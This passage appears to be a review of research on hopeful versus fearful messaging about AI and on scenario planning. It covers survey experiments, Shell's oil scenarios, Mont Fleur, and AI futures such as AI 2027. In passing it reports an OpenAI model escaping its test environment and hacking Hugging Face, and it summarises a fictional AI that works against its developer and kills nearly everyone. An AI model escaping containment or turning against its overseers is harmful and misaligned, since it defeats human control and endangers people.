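This survey can't show that one kind of hope causes action and the other prevents it. Someone who thinks that nature will fix the climate has probably never accepted that the problem is serious, and would be unlikely to sign a petition however they felt. The best experimental evidence that hope can cause action comes from the trials of fear, in which warnings had roughly twice the effect when they also said that the response works. Those trials mostly concern health, though, and the doubling comes from comparing different studies. Hornsey and Fielding's result fits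 the idea that false reassurance lowers effort, but the Facebook experiment found almost no effect.

Writers also can't easily control which kind of hope readers take from a message. Readers could take "Emissions have stopped growing" to mean that climate policies work and deserve more support, or that other people are already solving the problem. Hornsey and Fielding's readers seem to have reacted in a way closer to the second interpretation. A report that AI companies are making progress on alignment could have either effect. A fairer test would give everyone the same good news, tell half of them that it came from rules that still need public support and the rest that it came from a trend that will continue anyway, and then count how many in each group sign a petition.

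Hopeful messages about AI face a further difficulty that most health campaigns don't. A leaflet can promise that the tetanus vaccine works because doctors have seen it work for decades. No plan for controlling superintelligence has such a record, so a truthful writer can offer this kind of assurance only for smaller measures that do, such as the safety standards that Tegmark borrows from aircraft and medicines.

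## What do hopeful messages about AI change?

Some hopeful messages about AI say that the technology is dangerous but that people can reduce the danger. Others describe the good that AI will do. Climate research suggests that this difference matters. Researchers have tested both kinds of message about AI on thousands of people, but nearly always by asking for their opinions immediately afterwards.

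### Hope that people can reduce the danger

For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested a hopeful warning about AI. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article, and the fourth read nothing. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because malicious people misuse them or because they get out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

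The fearful article raised people's sense of danger the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% rated the risk that AI ends humanity as extremely high, compared with 2% of people who read nothing.

Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support. The hopeful article's readers were the most supportive on average, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. According to an automatically generated summary of her post, the hopeful article produced greater support, but her results do not establish this.

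The hopeful article did just as well at winning support for regulation, even though people who felt more afraid while reading were more likely to support it. Roniger attributes this to readers finding the hopeful article more credible and expecting regulation to work better after reading it. That fits the trials of fear appeals, in which warnings had more effect when they included a statement that the response works. But she didn't vary credibility or expected effectiveness separately, so her explanation depends on correlations among participants' answers.

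Fear had its largest effect on support for a more drastic measure, a six-month pause on some AI development. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support it, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to support a pause. Campaigners who want a regulator could therefore use a fearful or a hopeful tone, but those who want a pause would probably lose support by sounding hopeful.

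The hopeful and fearful articles both made people slightly more inclined to look up the risks or talk about them in the next six months. Strong feelings of either kind seemed to encourage this.

Roniger asks readers to treat her results with caution. She had only one summer, tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and found it hard to choose among statistical methods. She also used only one article for each tone, so an article's effect might come from something other than its tone, such as a better example. None of her articles was a positive vision. The hopeful one said that people might avoid a terrible future, but it did not describe a much better one.

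### Hope about what AI will do

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested the effect of good news about the technology itself in an online experiment with 2,142 Americans, with predictions registered in advance. The positive message said that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if governments also adopted efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative message said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half the readers of each message were told that the claims came from a scientist, and half that they came from the news. A control group read neither message.

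Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows the control group's average and how far each message moved it.

| Opinion | Control group | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.51 | +20.530 | −29.398 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | 41.65 | −4.234 | +5.447 |
| Government should help fund AI-run heating and cooling | 6.69 | +15.447 | −6.272 |
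| AI will be good for humanity | 32.82 | +1.827 | −10.507 |

The evidence that positive messages lowered support for regulation is weaker than the abstract implies. The fall of 4.234 points has a one-sided p-value of 0.069, which misses the study's own threshold of 0.05. If the message had no effect, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 7% of the time. The one-sided test is also lenient because it ignores the possibility that support might rise. The two-sided p-value is 0.138.

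The version attributed to the news lowered support significantly, by 5.991 points (one-sided p = 0.034), while the version attributed to a scientist lowered it by only 2.500. The two texts made the same claims, and the messenger made almost no difference to the other outcomes, so the news result alone is weak evidence. A small fall in support is plausible, but Brodeur and colleagues haven't demonstrated one. Either way, the average reader still favoured stricter regulation, at about 37 on a scale where 0 is neutral.

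The positive message clearly increased support for subsidies (one-sided p < 0.0001). This is partly to be expected, because the subsidy was for AI in heating and cooling systems and participants had just read that AI saves energy in buildings. More surprisingly, the message also made people without a paid chatbot subscription more likely to say they would buy one (up 8.029 points, two-sided p = 0.021), although it never mentioned chatbots. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people lump different technologies together as "AI". If so, a vision of AI curing cancer could create goodwill towards AI products unrelated to medicine.

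Roniger's hopeful article raised support for regulation and Brodeur's good news did not, but the experiments asked about different rules. Roniger's participants judged a general regulator, while Brodeur's judged environmental rules, which someone might reasonably think less necessary after learning that AI could cut emissions, without being complacent. The difference in results therefore doesn't establish that hope about safety helps steering and hope about benefits harms it.

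An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used a message much closer to the essays by Altman and Amodei. About 3,000 Americans took part in May 2024. Some read a mock news article of around 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read an equally long article on the harm AI could do in the same areas, and a control group read only a short definition of AI.

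The hopeful article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 on a seven-point scale, and the gloomy one lowered it by 0.67. The hopeful article did not reduce support for federal regulation, although the researchers had predicted it would. The gloomy article increased that support by 0.21 and made people more inclined to say that scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI applications. The hopeful article had no effect on that opinion either.

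In both experiments, negative messages changed more opinions than positive ones. For example, Brodeur's negative message also changed people's views of AI's effect on humanity, while the positive one did not. The difference may be partly due to the texts, because the positive message was about buildings and the negative one was about AI in general.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, describes two experiments and reports that telling people about a scientific consensus raised support for AI. But support for AI is weak evidence of whether people want to influence how companies develop it.

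### Hope in a political speech

In the largest trial, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024 and asked them for something closer to action. Some read a short speech by an invented politician, and the rest read no speech.

In the optimistic speech, the politician says AI and automation will raise productivity, create jobs and free workers for creative tasks, and promises that "misplaced fears" will not stop technological progress. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicts fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promises to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician mentions both possibilities and promises both kinds of policy.

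Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Speech | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

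Responses to the optimistic speech are some of the best evidence so far for the complacency hypothesis. People who read it saw less need for politicians to act and were less willing to sign a petition, mostly because fewer of them chose the pessimistic one. The effects are small, though, and the balanced speech reduced signing just as much even though it mentioned job losses, so optimism can't be the whole explanation. Battiston and colleagues found that the drop came mainly from people who had no settled view of AI beforehand. Perhaps hearing a politician discuss AI made the subject seem more complicated, leaving them too unsure to sign. The pessimistic speech convinced more people that politicians should do something, but no more of them were willing to sign.

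When people chose from a list of nine policies, those who had read the optimistic speech were slightly more likely than the control group to pick stricter regulation of AI and social media or the break-up of big technology companies. They were also more likely to pick tax credits for innovation. People can apparently doubt that politicians should "intervene" and still like particular interventions, so a study that includes only the general question may overestimate how far hope weakens support for rules.

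At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link to sign a petition. Almost 43% of the sample had said they would sign, but only about 3% did. Of those roughly 320 people, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to speeches, so nobody knows which speech led to the most signatures. Given the gap between intentions and signatures, other experiments in this field may overstate how many people would act, since nearly all of them measure only what people say they will do.

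About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey. The speeches no longer had a detectable effect on whether people wanted politicians to intervene (p = 0.80) or on which policies they preferred. A sample that size could easily miss an effect of three points, but it would probably have detected the pessimistic speech's 6.7-point effect if it had lasted. Between the surveys, Donald Trump won the US election and the German government fell, which may have made people forget a one-minute speech. Outside an experiment, people hear such messages more than once, and repetition might make the effect last longer.

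### Which messages campaigners find persuasive

Campaigners have run their own tests, mostly to find the best warning. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know what would lead Americans to sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 people 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. This forced people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they might have called everything important.

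Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children scored almost as high and were the most consistent, while messages about human extinction scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms explain reactions to AI.

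All 18 messages described harms, so the test can't show whether hopeful ones would do better. It also only ranks messages against each other, so a message about extinction can come last and still be better than no message, as Roniger's results suggest. And a compelling message doesn't always lead to action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

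The same researchers identified a group they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites" in a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. People in this group use AI eagerly and trust it more than most people do, but they also worry more than average about losing their jobs to it and protest more often. Enthusiasm about AI has not replaced concern, at least in this group.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends that communicators move away from stories about inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. The institute, a US non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, based its advice partly on survey experiments with 7,867 adults. But it ran those surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, before most people had used a chatbot, and tested messages about what AI is and the bias in it. The advice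 may be sound, but it is not evidence that hopeful visions work.

Only one of these tests included a full optimistic vision, and it used focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers sessions in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage.

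Participants did not believe many of the optimistic script's promises of miracles in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Nor did they accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or become an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Altman's writing makes similar promises. If the result holds more widely, the bigger risk may be that people dismiss such visions rather than become complacent.

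Engagious had more success with a script in favour of safety rules. It began with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, went on to future catastrophes, and ended with specific remedies such as government testing and a "kill switch". In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei to support its warnings about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the firm replaced those names with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants then found the future dangers much more plausible.

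These results are much weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, focus groups are usually small, and people in a group influence one another. The firm changed several parts of the script between rounds, including replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber, so the Hugging Face story may not explain all of the improvement. It also wrote the optimistic script as the "opposition" to the one it was trying to improve, and a team of AI enthusiasts might have written a better optimistic script. The sessions can suggest what to test next, such as whether optimistic claims are also more believable when they come with a real example.

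### What the public already thinks

Most Americans are not hopeful about AI to begin with. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative one, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), based on a larger survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, describes more balanced views, with people seeing both risks and benefits.

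In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, people who were more hopeful about AI were less likely to want more regulation, but many still did. The share who said the government had done too little was 83% among those who expected a very negative impact, 57% among those who expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact. Only about 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, were that optimistic, so the last figure is imprecise. The survey can't show that hope reduces the demand for rules, since people who distrust government may both like AI and dislike regulation.

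How much optimism people accept seems to depend on what it is about. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, asking about statements by well-known people without naming the speakers. In one, the investor Marc Andreessen called AI "quite possibly the most important—and best—thing our civilization has ever created" and said developing it was a moral obligation, not a risk to fear. Only 32% of voters agreed, and 31% disagreed.

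Altman's statement that faster scientific progress from AI could make the future "vastly better than the present" did better, with 38% agreeing, 18% disagreeing and 44% doing neither. Andreessen's statement made several claims at once, so voters may have objected to the praise, to the dismissal of risk or to being told that they had a duty. Altman's was mainly about science, where the public is most hopeful. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, but only 19% expected it to help the economy. Amodei's essay discusses cures at length, and people find that benefit easiest to believe.

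The most popular statement, with 60% agreement, was by Pope Leo XIV, who said that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". He was describing what AI's makers owe everyone else, not predicting a good future. Perhaps people like an ideal better when it comes with responsibilities for those in charge.

Toscano and Stone also tested how a candidate's position on AI affects votes. They told each participant about a candidate, randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting laws that make AI companies liable for harming children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation of AI hurt them in all six states that the survey examined closely. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people often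 misjudge how they will vote. Their institute has also campaigned against limits on state regulation of AI.

The preference for caution extends beyond the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. The preference was clear in every country except China, where the result pointed the same way but could have been due to chance. Writers of positive visions are therefore addressing people who mostly want rules already, and the experiments suggest that a short hopeful text changes support for rules by a few points at most.

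### What nobody has tested

No published trial seems to have shown that a hopeful message about AI changed what anyone did. Battiston's petitions came closest, but their signatures could not be traced to a particular message. In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, with a planned 1,500 participants. Some would watch a video on how technology replaces workers and others a video on how it makes them more productive. The one behaviour the trial includes is whether people opt in to learning new skills, which is a way of adapting to an AI future rather than steering it.

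The messages in these experiments are also a poor match for the ones people encounter elsewhere. Participants read a few hundred words, once, from a scientist, a journalist or an invented politician, not a full essay attributed to an AI company's chief executive. Brodeur and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the news, but neither stood to make money from it. People also usually hear both hopeful and frightening accounts of AI in the same week, often from people arguing with each other, while most of these experiments gave them only one.

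The biggest gap in the evidence is that no trial has measured how a positive vision affects officials, who have the most influence because they decide whether to require safety tests. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had degrees, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with everyone else. The first group cared less about putting safety ahead of innovation, but more about having governments rather than companies in charge. Many officials come from similar backgrounds, so they might respond to a vision differently from the general public, though a well-paid manager answering a survey may not respond as a regulator drafting a bill would.

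AI developers are also missing from this research, although Amodei's case for hope is largely about them. An AI company could test his argument cheaply by giving a random half of its new engineers *Machines of Loving Grace* and the other half his later essay on the dangers of AI, then counting how many in each group had moved to safety work a year later.

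## Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Trials of hopeful messages about AI have not included officials, but officials and executives have used stories about the future for decades. In scenario planning, a group writes several accounts of how the world might develop and checks its plans against each one. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) traces the practice to American and French government agencies in the 1950s. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used it.

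People judge scenario planning by whether its stories come true, whether it leads to better decisions, or whether it helps rivals agree. It can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. A company that prepares for a fire has decided well even if the fire never happens, and rivals can agree on a bad decision.

### How it works

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes a common version of scenario planning. Suppose a health ministry must decide how many radiologists to train, and training each one takes more than ten years.

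1. The ministry fixes a question and a date: who will read hospital scans in 2040?
2. A mixed group lists what could change the answer, such as an ageing population, cheaper scanners, better AI and the law on medical errors.
3. The group sorts the list by importance and uncertainty. Ageing matters but is nearly certain, so it goes into every scenario.
4. The group picks two important uncertainties that don't depend much on each other. Here they are whether AI can read scans reliably and whether the law lets a hospital rely on AI without a doctor's signature.
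5. Crossing the two gives four worlds. The group describes life in each and gives it a name.
6. The ministry tests its options in all four.

| | A doctor must sign | AI may decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI is reliable | *Countersigned*: doctors approve thousands of correct readings | *Empty Reading Room*: hospitals need few radiologists |
| AI misses rare cases | *Full House*: demand for radiologists keeps growing | *Blind Spot*: errors pile up and hospitals want their radiologists back |

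Halving the number of trainees suits only the *Empty Reading Room*. Training the usual number on a broader course, so that they can move to other specialities, may not be the best choice in any of the worlds, but the ministry could accept it in all four. Planners call such an option robust.

GO-Science used the method to ask how British society might change by 2050 as the country tries to reach net zero emissions. The two uncertainties were how far people trust each other and their institutions, and how fast the economy and technology grow. GO-Science advises planners not to reserve attractive names for the scenarios they prefer, and to steer groups away from pure utopias and dystopias, because most futures will be a mixture.

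The ministry's four worlds are exploratory scenarios, which describe what might happen whether or not anybody wants it, while normative scenarios describe what people want to happen. Most positive visions of AI are normative but easy to mistake for exploratory ones. Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", for instance, reads like one scenario from an exploratory set, published without the others.

### Working back from a goal

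Backcasting starts from a normative scenario and works back to the present. GO-Science's *Backcasting* (2024) describes a workshop in which groups build a timeline of the key steps and changes. If our ministry wants every patient in 2040 to get a scan result the same day, from somebody answerable for mistakes, it might reason as follows. Hospitals will need about three years to install the system, so they must start by 2037. They won't start until parliament has settled who pays when AI misses a tumour, say by 2034. Parliament will want to see the results of a large trial first, perhaps by 2031, so somebody has to fund that trial soon.

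Like mental contrasting, this method pairs a goal with the obstacles to it, but planners also set dates and name who must act. It is also a good way to find gaps in a vision, such as Altman's first step of solving alignment, which he doesn't explain.

The best evidence on what happens afterwards comes from Jaco Quist of Delft University of Technology and two colleagues, who revisited three Dutch backcasting projects five to ten years after they had ended. One had imagined replacing much of the meat people eat with new protein foods. The projects could lead to considerable later research, business activity and policy work, but they did not do so automatically. Where they did, that work stayed in niches and had not transformed the wider food system or economy. The evaluation had no comparison group, and some of the people involved might have worked on meat substitutes anyway.

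GO-Science admits that it is hard to prove the impact of such work afterwards. It thinks the benefit comes from decision-makers taking part, and that handing them a finished report does much less. If so, publishing a finished essay on a chief executive's website is a poor way to get the method's benefits.

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, who ran the department that wrote Shell's scenarios from 1971 to 1981, gives the classic account in *Scenarios* (1985).

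In the 1960s, Shell planned with forecasts that assumed existing trends would continue. Longer-term studies suggested that buyers would soon want more oil than producers wished to sell. Wack's first set of global scenarios covered a sensible range of growth rates and taxes, but Shell's managers could not use it. He concluded that a list of uncertainties is useless until people understand what drives them.

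So his team asked what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but could not usefully spend the extra income from pumping much faster, and oil in the ground kept its value better than dollars in a bank. Indonesia needed the money but had limited reserves. No producer had both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the income, so none had a reason to supply what the West expected to buy. A sharp rise in prices started to look nearly certain.

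In September 1972, Wack's team showed top management six scenarios. Three assumed a disruption in supply around 1975 and varied the response to it. The other three assumed that somehow there would be enough oil, which was what most managers believed. Wack called one of these the "three miracles" scenario, because it needed three very unlikely things to happen together:

- Explorers had to find huge reserves everywhere at once. Shell's own staff put the chance at 30% for each oil region taken separately. If the regions were independent, even three of them would all succeed less than 3% of the time.
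- Every major producer had to run down its reserves to suit its customers.
- Nothing could go wrong, since there would be no spare capacity to cover a war, an accident or a surge in demand.

Wack's method is the most useful part of the story for anyone who writes positive visions. He worked out in detail what the future his colleagues hoped for would require, and this persuaded them that it would not happen. Somebody could do the same for an AI future by listing everything that has to go right at once. A vision that survived this test would deserve more confidence than an untested one.

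The effect on decisions was smaller. Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios. Shell also warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, but Wack's team expected them to react only after a disruption. In 1973, the team dropped the optimistic branch of the scenarios and told refiners and marketers that they were about to become a low-growth industry. The embargo came that October, about two years earlier than the disruption in the 1972 scenarios. Wack writes that it soon convinced any managers who still had doubts.

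Wack's team got the direction right but the date wrong. The evidence that its scenarios improved Shell's decisions is Wack's own account. He says that Shell adjusted faster because it had given its national companies more freedom, but he doesn't compare its results with its rivals', and the embargo itself evidently helped persuade Shell.

*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), by the historian Jenny Andersson, draws on the scenario archives in Oxford and is more sceptical. Andersson thinks Wack's articles, and the consultants who later sold the method, turned the episode into a myth. Shell was also not alone in expecting problems with oil supply. A BP study had predicted that OPEC, the exporters' organisation, would restrict supply, and in 1972 President Nixon had acknowledged a coming fuel shortage.

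She also shows that Shell used scenarios to influence other people. Its planners circulated early scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC. The planners also wanted to give managers a mental image of the company's future success. When environmentalists and oil producers argued that resources were limited, Shell responded with scenarios of innovation and renewed growth. In a 1979 planning document, Shell considered how to involve local people in drilling projects so that they would feel they were "creating their own future" and object less.

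The archives contain almost nothing from before the late 1980s about how burning fossil fuels affects the atmosphere. The team was famous for questioning its managers' assumptions, yet it left out the question that would matter most for the industry, or at least did not write it down there. The interests of the people who commission exploratory scenarios limit what those scenarios cover, and this applies to companies that sell AI too.

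Admirers still credit scenario planning with successes at Shell. According to strategy+business, it warned the company's directors of the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, the price collapse of 1986, the fall of the Soviet Union and other events. But a department that writes several scenarios every few years will describe some that come true, and nobody seems to have counted those that didn't. A history of the Shell scenarios in Harvard Business Review (2013) says they were never really about prediction. That is a fair defence, but anyone who makes it can no longer cite the 1973 shock as proof that the method works.

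### Mont Fleur

In September 1991, with apartheid ending and no agreement on what would replace it, 22 South Africans met at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town. They included politicians, activists, academics, trade unionists and business people. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell, led the discussions. Over three workshops the group cut thirty possible stories about the next ten years to nine, and then to four. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) describes them:

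- *Ostrich*: the white government refuses a real settlement and stays unrepresentative.
- *Lame Duck*: there is a settlement, but the new government is too constrained to act.
- *Icarus*: a new government spends far beyond its means to end poverty quickly, and the economy crashes.
- *Flight of the Flamingos*: sound policies let everyone rise slowly together.

Three of the four scenarios end in failure, and each of those three was some powerful group's preferred plan. The participants disagreed about nearly everything, but they arrived at the hopeful scenario by accepting that the other plans would not work. They discussed only what could plausibly happen, leaving aside what they wanted to happen. When someone proposed that China's Red Army would help to liberate the country, the group dropped the story because nobody could make it believable.

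The group published the scenarios in a newspaper, made a video with cartoons, and presented them to more than fifty organisations. President F. W. de Klerk reportedly responded, "I am not an Ostrich." *Icarus* got the most attention, according to the consultancy Reos Partners, where Kahane now works. Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, the leading economists of the African National Congress (ANC), presented the scenarios to its leadership, including Nelson Mandela. The ANC won power in 1994 and surprised many people with its cautious budgets.

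Mboweni became governor of the central bank in 1999 and said in his inaugural address that "we are not Icarus", according to Thought Leader. Manuel, who was finance minister for over a decade, told Kahane that there was no straight line from Mont Fleur to the government's 1996 economic strategy. But he said a fair amount could be traced back to Mont Fleur, and that he could still recite the scenarios with his eyes closed.

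This is better evidence than any so far in the debate about AI visions. The decision-makers said that a set of stories had shaped their thinking, and one of them used the stories' vocabulary in office seven years later. But this is testimony, and most of it comes through Kahane, whose career rests partly on the method. Looking back, Mail & Guardian (2007) claimed only that the exercise had made "some contribution".

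Other causes are easy to find. South Africans set up dozens of forums in those years to bring opponents together, and Global Business Network itself says these forums typically produced friendships like those formed at Mont Fleur. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* lists several rival scenario exercises, including one by Clem Sunter of the mining company Anglo American. Sunter had been presenting his "High Road" and "Low Road" scenarios to audiences since the 1980s, and he also presented his work to ANC leaders. Foreign investors would also have pushed any new government towards tight budgets.

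Even if Mont Fleur helped to rule out *Icarus*, people disagree about whether that was right. South Africa avoided a financial crash and kept its democracy, but its unemployment rate has stayed among the highest in the world, which is hard to reconcile with everyone rising together. The exercise's real achievement was agreement among rivals, but that agreement was incomplete because the organisers did not include the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter.

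Global Business Network warns planners to keep scenarios (what might happen) separate from visions (what we want) and action plans (what we will do). People could discuss taboo subjects at Mont Fleur because they were only telling stories and didn't have to commit to anything. Amodei's essay on the benefits of AI mixes all three.

### The experiments

Unlike case studies, experiments can show what would have happened without the scenarios, but few researchers have run them. Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments, all on students.

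Two of the three studies tested whether scenarios make people less confident, which would be useful because overconfidence leads to bad decisions. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin and give a range they were confident each figure would fall within. They gave wider ranges after working with several scenarios, so they had become less certain. In Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), by contrast, psychology students who read scenarios before forecasting things like world population decades ahead were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about their subject, so either difference might explain the conflict.

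The third experiment, in Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), involved 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning made them less susceptible to whether a choice was framed as a gain or a loss. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just worked through an elaborate exercise may well feel they decided better.

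Phadnis and colleagues instead tested experts, including transport planners and company executives, who judged real proposals for the next thirty years of American roads, ports and railways. The experts gave their views before a scenario workshop, again after studying one scenario, and again after hearing about all the scenarios.

Most of the experts' judgements changed, but their average confidence did not. In the workshop at an ocean port, it was 81% both before and after. Experts who were completely certain at the start changed their minds about half as often as the rest. When an expert's view of a project shifted after studying a single scenario, it became more favourable 63% of the time if the project was useful in that scenario, compared with 47% across all projects. This result is partly circular, because the group's own votes decided which projects counted as useful. Readers of positive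 visions should still expect a similar effect, since a person who studies only one future will tend to favour whatever suits it.

In the last workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between funding specific projects and more flexible arrangements. The share of choices for specific projects fell from 65% to 50% after the experts considered several scenarios. Flexibility is usually sensible when the future is uncertain, though it can also be a way to avoid deciding. None of these workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

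*Overcoming strategic persistence* measured performance more directly, in a business game that players could win only by abandoning a strategy that had worked before. Analysing several scenarios helped players switch because it made them believe in the new strategy. How much it helped depended on how well they had been doing.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that working through scenarios can make experts' probability estimates less coherent. He asked political experts to consider scenarios for the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Beforehand, the probabilities they gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158% (Econlib, 2006).

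An expert might start by giving Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying whole. Then she imagines Quebec leaving while the rest holds together, the Atlantic provinces staying with Ontario, and Alberta moving closer to the United States. Each story is vivid, so she gives each one 20% or 25% but forgets to lower the 80%, and her probabilities add up to more than 100%. Tetlock's experts also raised their estimates for things that never happened, which made them less accurate. The open-minded specialists, whom he called foxes, were affected most. Experts with one big theory, whom he called hedgehogs, generally forecast worse, but here their habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them.

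Training can apparently prevent the mistake. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of training in scenarios, training in probability, or none. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures but also warned them against probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Over the next several months, people with scenario training forecast real events more accurately than people with none, and people with probability training did better still.

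Among forecasters working alone, those with training were modestly more accurate than those without. The Brier score measures the gap between forecasts and events, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). In the first week of a question, these forecasters scored 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

Scenarios therefore had mixed effects in the experiments. They make people more flexible and more willing to change course, but they can also distort people's estimates of what is likely unless someone checks the arithmetic. This matters for the complacency hypothesis because a detailed story of AI curing cancer could make a cure feel more probable without offering any new evidence. A detailed story of AI killing everyone could make that outcome feel more probable too, and the same reader could be affected by both.

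### Scenarios about AI

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In 2027, the company finds signs that its newest system is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps going because it fears a Chinese rival, and within a few years AI has killed nearly everyone. In the other, it shuts the system down and rebuilds with models whose reasoning people can follow, which leads to great wealth and leaves a small committee with enormous power.

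The team wrote the disastrous ending first. It added the second to show a more hopeful way things could go from roughly the same start, but did not recommend that ending as a plan. Its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, does recommend what people should do.

Both endings of AI 2027 share the same first two years. The story splits over what its fictional company, OpenBrain, does, and neither branch has slow AI progress. It is a detailed forecast with a fork near the end, so it is easier to check than most visions. In early 2026, its team judged that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about two-thirds of the pace in the story. A new forecasting model that the team published in December 2025 put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. The forecast was partly inaccurate, and some readers took this as proof that the exercise had failed, but the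 fork still describes a choice that a company could face in 2029 as easily as in 2027.

Other groups have used scenarios to describe success. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, ran a worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to describe a hopeful world in 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years and there had been no major war or catastrophe. They supplied a timeline of events from 2022 onwards and short stories about daily life. The contest used a kind of backcasting, in which the ending was fixed and entrants had to explain how the world got there. But because the rules required success, the entries are not evidence of how likely it is.

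The Foresight Institute took a narrower approach in 2025, with two scenarios set in 2035. In one, societies choose human-controlled AI tools instead of fully autonomous systems. In the other, they focus on decentralised technologies that favour defence over attack. Both involve choices that a government could start making now.

There is little evidence that any of these scenarios changed a decision. The strongest concerns *AI 2027*, the darkest of them. In May 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might ever need to pause, Vance wondered whether China would pause too. Most think-tank reports don't reach a vice-president, but his remarks fall short of a stated intention to act. No published evaluation seems to have traced a law, a budget or a delayed release to *AI 2027*, and the hopeful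 scenarios appear to have had even less attention from people in power.

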